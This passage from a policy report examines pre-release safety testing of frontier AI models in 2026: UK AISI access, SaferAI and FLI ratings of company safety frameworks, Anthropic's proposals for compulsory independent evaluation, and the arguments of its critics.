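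The same month, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British until American officials had tested them. UK AISI could test such a model later, but *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that this would be too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

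Britain announced on 12 October that its access to OpenAI and Anthropic models would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that Britain would test the latest models but would not promise that the deal would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

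### Companies' own commitments

Where neither a law nor an agreement applies, the public has to rely on the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

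Much of the problem is the wording. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its word. Several companies measure their risk against what competitors have released, which could let standards fall across the industry. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the written frameworks, and a company with a vague one may test more carefully than it promises. The scores date from 2025, and some of the frameworks have probably changed since.

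The Future of Life Institute's expert panel was only slightly less critical in summer 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates little outside input. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

### Proposals to make outside testing compulsory

Anthropic has asked for tougher rules than any of these. Its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for qualified independent evaluators and government power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). The tests would address four risks, including biological weapons. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's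 chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to stop risky training.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic already pays for a lot of outside testing, so a legal duty would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does little. This is a reason to check the plan's details, but it doesn't show that testing is a bad idea.

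Sacks had also attacked the computing threshold in a bill he said Anthropic had written. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern is reasonable for any rule based on computing alone, because the cost of 10²⁵ operations keeps falling. The financial conditions in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most start-ups, so a bill that kept them would largely avoid this problem.

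The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that requiring tests is unnecessary because the leading developers already let CAISI test their models. It also warns that any regulator that can delay a release will become a political tool. The institute made the first argument in May, and it has looked weaker since September, when British testers lost access to a model because of a request from another government. The warning about political misuse is serious, but the US government showed in June that it could take a model offline without a new law. A statute could at least require it to publish its reasons and let the developer appeal to a court, as the Center for American Progress recommends.

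A duty to test can also be weak in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for compulsory CAISI evaluation before release. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The strength of the duty would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time, and its budget is small. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than the new industry of private assessors that the plan assumes. For either kind of tester, the law would also need to set a minimum amount of time and access. Otherwise, a developer could comply by arranging a rushed test of an early version.

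Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026). That improves the chances of a federal testing bill, but President Trump could still veto it.
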